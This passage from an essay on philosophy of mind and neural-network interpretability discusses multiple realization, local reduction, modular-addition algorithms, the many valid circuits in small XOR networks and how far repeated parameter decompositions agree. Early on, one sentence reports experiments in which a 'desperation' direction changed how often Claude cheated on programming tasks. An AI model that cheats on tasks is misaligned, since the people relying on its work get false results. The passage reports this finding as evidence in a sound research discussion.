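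A third reply is to replace the concept. Doing so caused no problem with the copula-verb detector, because nobody needed it to match a category of grammar. Lewis thought that reducing a theory usually involves revising it, so some replacement is normal. But sometimes people ask because they care about the everyday concept. A developer may want to know whether a model will act desperately under pressure, and an account of some unfamiliar property helps only if it also predicts the behavior that people would call desperate.

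The objection succeeds when none of these replies is available. This can happen when nothing comes close to filling the role, as with phlogiston, or when even the clear examples of a feature share no causes and effects. For example, if desperation in a story and desperation over a failing program involved unrelated states in the model, no single role would cover both, however precisely we defined it. The experiments on Claude are evidence that these states are related, because a direction the researchers extracted from stories also changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks.

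## One role with several realizers

Even a precisely defined role can have more than one realizer. Two networks may perform it with different weights, and a single network may contain several parts that all pass the tests for it. Philosophers call this *multiple realization* when the realizers differ in relevant ways. For decades, most philosophers of mind thought multiple realization made reduction impossible.

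### The argument against reduction

In 1967, Hilary Putnam pointed out that humans, reptiles and octopuses can presumably all feel pain. Their nervous systems differ so much that they probably share no physical state that occurs when they are in pain and never otherwise. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science above physics. Together, the two arguments run as follows:

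1. One property can have physically different realizers.
2. To reduce a property, we have to match it by law with a single physical kind.
3. The only physical description that covers all the realizers is a list: N₁ or N₂ or N₃, and so on.
4. A list of unlike things is not a physical kind, because no physical law mentions it.
5. Therefore, we cannot reduce the property.

Fodor's example for the third premise is money. Economists have generalizations about monetary exchange, such as Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. Every exchange is a physical event, but some involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills, and some signing a check. It would be an enormous coincidence if these events formed a physical kind, and a law would also have to cover every currency that could exist. Fodor grants that this is an empirical question and that his argument is not conclusive.

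### Reducing one kind of system at a time

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepts most of this argument but rejects the second premise. A reduction has to match a property with a physical state only within one kind of system. The bridge law then has the form

If a system has structure S, it has M exactly when it has P.

The physical realizer P of a causal role can differ between humans and octopuses. Temperature is a textbook case of reduction, yet its realizer also varies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. In a gas, temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a plasma it is something else, and even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature.

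Brains differ from person to person and change after injuries, so S may have to be very narrow. Kim says this could make the research not worth doing, but each person's psychology would still be reducible to that person's neurobiology. Narrowness matters less for artificial networks, because millions of copies of a model can run on the same weights. Kim also allows P to be a list within one system, which covers backups like the neurons A and D in the enlarged match detector.

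Kim uses jade again to explain a drawback of local reduction. Suppose we discovered that every piece of green jade ever examined was jadeite. Each piece would fit the generalization "jade is green", but even together they would give us no evidence about nephrite. In the same way, a law about pain that researchers have confirmed only in humans may not hold for creatures with different realizers. Kim concludes that there can be a separate science of pain for each kind of structure, but no unified one.

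Studying one realizer can still help us understand the role in general. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, compare a cognitive scientist to someone who watches chess without knowing the rules. A row of identical pieces is a good clue that they all move in the same way, even though a pawn's shape is not essential to its role and coconuts could serve as pawns. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly started from weights when they studied the copula-verb detector, and worked out a role that nobody had specified.

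### Mechanisms that divide a role between them

Kim's answer assumes that each realizer performs the whole role. Khalidi (2005), in *Against Functional Reductionism in Cognitive Science*, argues that this can fail even within one animal. The evidence comes from experiments by Ned Kalin and colleagues on fear in infant rhesus monkeys:

| Threat | Main response | Drugs that changed the response |
|---|---|---|
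| Being alone in a cage | Cooing | Drugs that act on the opiate system |
| A stranger who avoids eye contact | Freezing | Diazepam |
| A stranger who stares | Barking and baring teeth, with some cooing | Diazepam, for the barking |

Diazepam had no significant effect on cooing, and the opiate drugs had none on freezing or barking. Khalidi infers that no single physiological state plays the role of fear. It is as if, in Lewis's detective story, Plum did some of the things the detective attributed to X and Peacock did the rest, so that nobody was X. The mismatch would be worse if Peacock had also done some of what the detective attributed to Y, because one person would then fill parts of two roles. Fear may be like this too, since the hormone cortisol rises in some frightened animals but also during bold and exuberant behavior.

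Khalidi objects to replacing fear with three narrower states that fit the physiology, because we would then lose the generalization that links threatening situations to defensive behavior. He points out that biologists and others still find categories such as "lizard" and "weed" useful, although they match nothing in biological classification.

The drug results are weaker evidence than the argument needs, because the monkeys might have one state of fear with a separate pathway to each behavior, and the drugs might act on those pathways. Also, a role can sometimes be reduced even when several mechanisms divide it. In the small equality network, the neuron h₁ is above zero only when x₁ is larger, and h₂ only when x₂ is larger, so the two neurons divide the role of registering a difference. We could still reduce the role to the pair, because the next layer adds their values, so a difference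 in either direction has the same effect. If the mechanisms of fear have no such common effects, Khalidi is right that only the narrower roles are reducible.

### Too many realizers?

Another objection is that local reduction may never reach a stable kind. Two people's brains differ in detail, and so does one person's brain at two moments. If pain is identical to its realizer, and the realizer is a slightly different physical state each time, then there seems to be no single thing that pain is in general. The exact state also seems too specific to be the cause. Suppose h₁ is 2 and the equality network reports that the pairs disagree. The report would have been the same if h₁ had been 2.1, so it did not depend on the exact value.

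The objection succeeds, however, only if we cannot say in lower-level terms what the realizers have in common. In that case, we would be left with Kim's view that pain in general is only a concept. But even a role with infinitely many realizers can have a lower-level property that they all share. Indefinitely many arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, but they all have the same mean kinetic energy, which is a physical quantity. Likewise, infinitely many values of h₁ and h₂ register a difference, but in all of them at least one neuron is above zero, and we can explain the effects of them all with one derivation.

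The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro has proposed a test for when two realizers are relevantly different, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains using corkscrews. A red corkscrew and a blue one are not different realizers of the role, because color makes no difference to removing corks. The same is true of a steel corkscrew and an aluminum one, if both metals are strong enough. Many differences between networks are like this. If we double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, or swap the positions of two neurons along with all their connections, we change the weight matrices without changing the computation.

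Shapiro then poses a dilemma. If two realizers have the same causally relevant properties, they count as only one realizer. If they have few such properties in common, the laws that hold of both will be "numbingly dull", like "mousetraps catch mice". But realizers can fall between these extremes, sharing part of a mechanism but not the rest. In a functional reduction, a practical test is whether the third step needs a different derivation for each realizer and, if so, where the derivations diverge.

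We can also make a role look multiply realized by describing it coarsely and its realizers finely. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale criticized the usual examples for this. In those examples, any state with roughly the right inputs and outputs counts as pain, but small differences between brains are treated as differences in kind.

### Two algorithms for modular addition

Networks that add numbers on a circle show how much the level of description matters. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues argued that small transformers learn at least two algorithms for this task. In the *clock*, the network multiplies sines and cosines to find the angle of the sum, as Nanda and colleagues had described. In the *pizza*, it averages the two numbers' positions on the circle and computes the answer from that average, as in the network that Yip and colleagues later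 explained. Small changes in the training settings or starting weights could determine which algorithm a network learned, and some networks ran several in parallel.

In their ideal forms, the two algorithms give different scores to an answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

With a modulus of 7 and a frequency of 1, 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 both give 2. The algorithms agree on the answer but not on how far it leads the next best one:

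| Sum | Lead in the clock | Lead in the pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 5 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 3 + 6 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

This was a natural example of multiple realization until later work questioned it. Gavin McCracken, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both kinds of network follow the same scheme, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, the remainders after division by 5 and by 7 determine any number from 0 to 34. The modulus 113 is prime, so it has no such factors, but each frequency narrows down the answers in a similar way. Frequency 14 favors answers about 8 apart, and frequency 35 favors answers a little over 3 apart. With enough frequencies, only the right answer scores well on all of them. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*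 (2025) also argues that networks with fixed attention and those with learned attention represent the numbers in equivalent ways.

The second frequency that Yip and colleagues found in their network fits this view because it brought a pizza's scores closer to the clock's formula.

Whether the clock and the pizza both realize the role depends on how much the role includes:

| What the role requires | What can fill it |
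|---|---|
| Giving the right remainder | The clock, the pizza, or a lookup table of all the sums |
| Choosing the answer that several frequencies favor together | The clock or the pizza |
| Giving each answer the score cos(w(a + b − c)) at every frequency | The clock |
| Doing so at the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | Only those clock networks that use these frequencies |

None of these descriptions is correct for every purpose, but once we have chosen one, the weights determine what fills the role it describes. For the second description, the clock and the pizza share the last part of the explanation, which shows why agreement among frequencies singles out the right answer, but they need separate explanations of how the network computes each frequency's scores. In a local reduction, then, one part of the derivation can cover many networks while another part covers only a few.

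### Thousands of explanations for one network

Researchers sometimes cannot settle on one explanation even for a single network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, which they did in two ways.

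In the first search, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then listed every way of interpreting a circuit's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the recorded activations. In the second search, they started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for sets of neurons that matched the algorithms' inner variables with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%.

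| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR by themselves | 85 |
| Interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Interpretations in total | 45,543 |
| Algorithms that matched the network perfectly | Both |
| Ways of locating these two algorithms in the network | 159 |

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons wide to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to locate an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

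Méloux and colleagues regard most of these explanations as incompatible, but their detailed lists for another XOR network suggest that many are compatible. The value of one neuron in that network's first layer is highest when neither input is true, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. Depending on where we draw the line between "on" and "off", the neuron detects either "neither" or "not both". Both interpretations are true, but each leaves out part of what the neuron tracks.

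Other interpretations differ only in cases that the search never tested. In four of them, two neurons P and Q feed the output. P is on when the inputs match, and Q is on when they differ, so exactly one of them is on at any time. Four logic gates could then produce the right output:

| P | Q | "Q" | "not P" | "Q and not P" | "Q or not P" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | off | off | off | off |
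| off | on | on | on | on | on |
| on | on | on | off | off | on |
| off | off | off | on | off | on |

No input produces the last two rows, but interchange interventions do. If we copy P from an input where it is on to one where it is off, both neurons are on. Copying in the opposite direction turns both off. The outputs in these two cases would rule out at least three of the four gates. This part of the disagreement exists because the search for interpretations used only ordinary inputs.

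The second search did use interventions, but some of its results are the same explanation in different words. Two of the four formulas that fit this network are "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)". These are logically equivalent, and Méloux and colleagues located them in the same neurons. They differ only in which value of each neuron counts as "true".

The number of circuits is also a poor guide to the number of mechanisms, because the test requires only that a circuit work by itself. In the enlarged match detector, A and D do the same job, so we can keep A, D or both, which gives three valid circuits. Adding the idle neuron A′ doubles this to six, since we can include it or leave it out. Each further idle neuron doubles the number again, which may explain part of the growth in larger networks.

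Some of the variety does seem to be in the network itself. In the same XOR network, either of two neurons can stand for "at least one input is true", and relabeling does not remove this difference. The two neurons might be backups for each other, or each might do part of a job that requires both. Ablating them separately and together would help distinguish these possibilities.

A researcher with several candidates should therefore look for an intervention for which they predict different results. If no such intervention exists, the candidates may be the same explanation in different notations. If the network's response to one favors a single candidate, the earlier evidence was too weak to decide between them. The role has several realizers only if more than one part can perform it in the full network, and a complete reduction then has to include them all. These tests also need limits on the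 alignment map, because the triviality theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that unrestricted maps can match a network to many algorithms perfectly.

### Do repeated decompositions agree?

Parameter decomposition starts from random values, so two runs on the same network can return different parts. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much they differ. For each vector in one run, they found the most similar vector in the other and computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then averaged these best matches:

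| What they compared | Average best match |
|---|---|
| U vectors | 0.48 |
| V vectors | 0.52 |
| Whole subcomponents (UVᵀ) | 0.28 |
| U and V vectors before training | 0.13 each |
| Whole subcomponents before training | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Transcoders trained to reproduce the model's final output | 0.44 |

The decompositions agree well above chance but far from completely. Whole subcomponents agree less than their vectors do because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their U and V vectors, so both have to match. The average doesn't show whether about a quarter of the subcomponents match almost perfectly and the rest hardly at all, or whether nearly all of them match loosely.

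Two runs can find the same mechanism and still score low. For example, if a matrix passes two numbers on unchanged, one run might split it along the coordinate axes and the other along axes turned by 45°. Both splits add up to the same matrix, but the best matches would be 0.71 for the vectors and 0.5 for the whole subcomponents. Grouping subcomponents into larger components should remove such differences, yet it raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32. The arbitrary choice of axes therefore probably explains little of the disagreement, unless the grouping was unreliable.

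Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. They suspect that many may be equally faithful, partly because training succeeds easily when there are many good solutions. But the runs could also differ because the training losses don't constrain the result enough or because the optimization stopped at imperfect solutions. The higher score for some transcoders is not a reason to prefer them, since a method can return the same misleading parts every time. We could test whether two decompositions disagree about the network by using each to predict the effects of the same change to the weights.

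### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Requiring an explanation to identify a unique circuit is too strict, though researchers often write about "the circuit" for a behavior as if there could be only one. In the enlarged match detector, either of two neurons can do the job, so it would be false to explain the behavior by saying that only one can. Méloux and colleagues also mention classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the same motions in different terms and make identical predictions.

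One alternative is to accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute about distributed alignment search. Critics said the method could find directions that work by activating a normally dormant pathway. Its defenders replied, among other things, that such a direction still allows prediction and control. That reply is enough for someone who only wants to steer the model. But a functional reduction also claims that the state has certain effects in normal operation, and a direction that works only through a dormant pathway does not have those effects.

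Others would choose the simplest explanation, for instance the circuit with the fewest parts. Méloux and colleagues found that this did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that we should dismiss a quite different candidate because it has one more node. It makes sense to test simple explanations first, since they are often easier to refute, but choosing the simplest of several explanations that all pass can mislead. For example, the smallest circuits for the enlarged match detector contain either A or D but never both, so each leaves out a backup.
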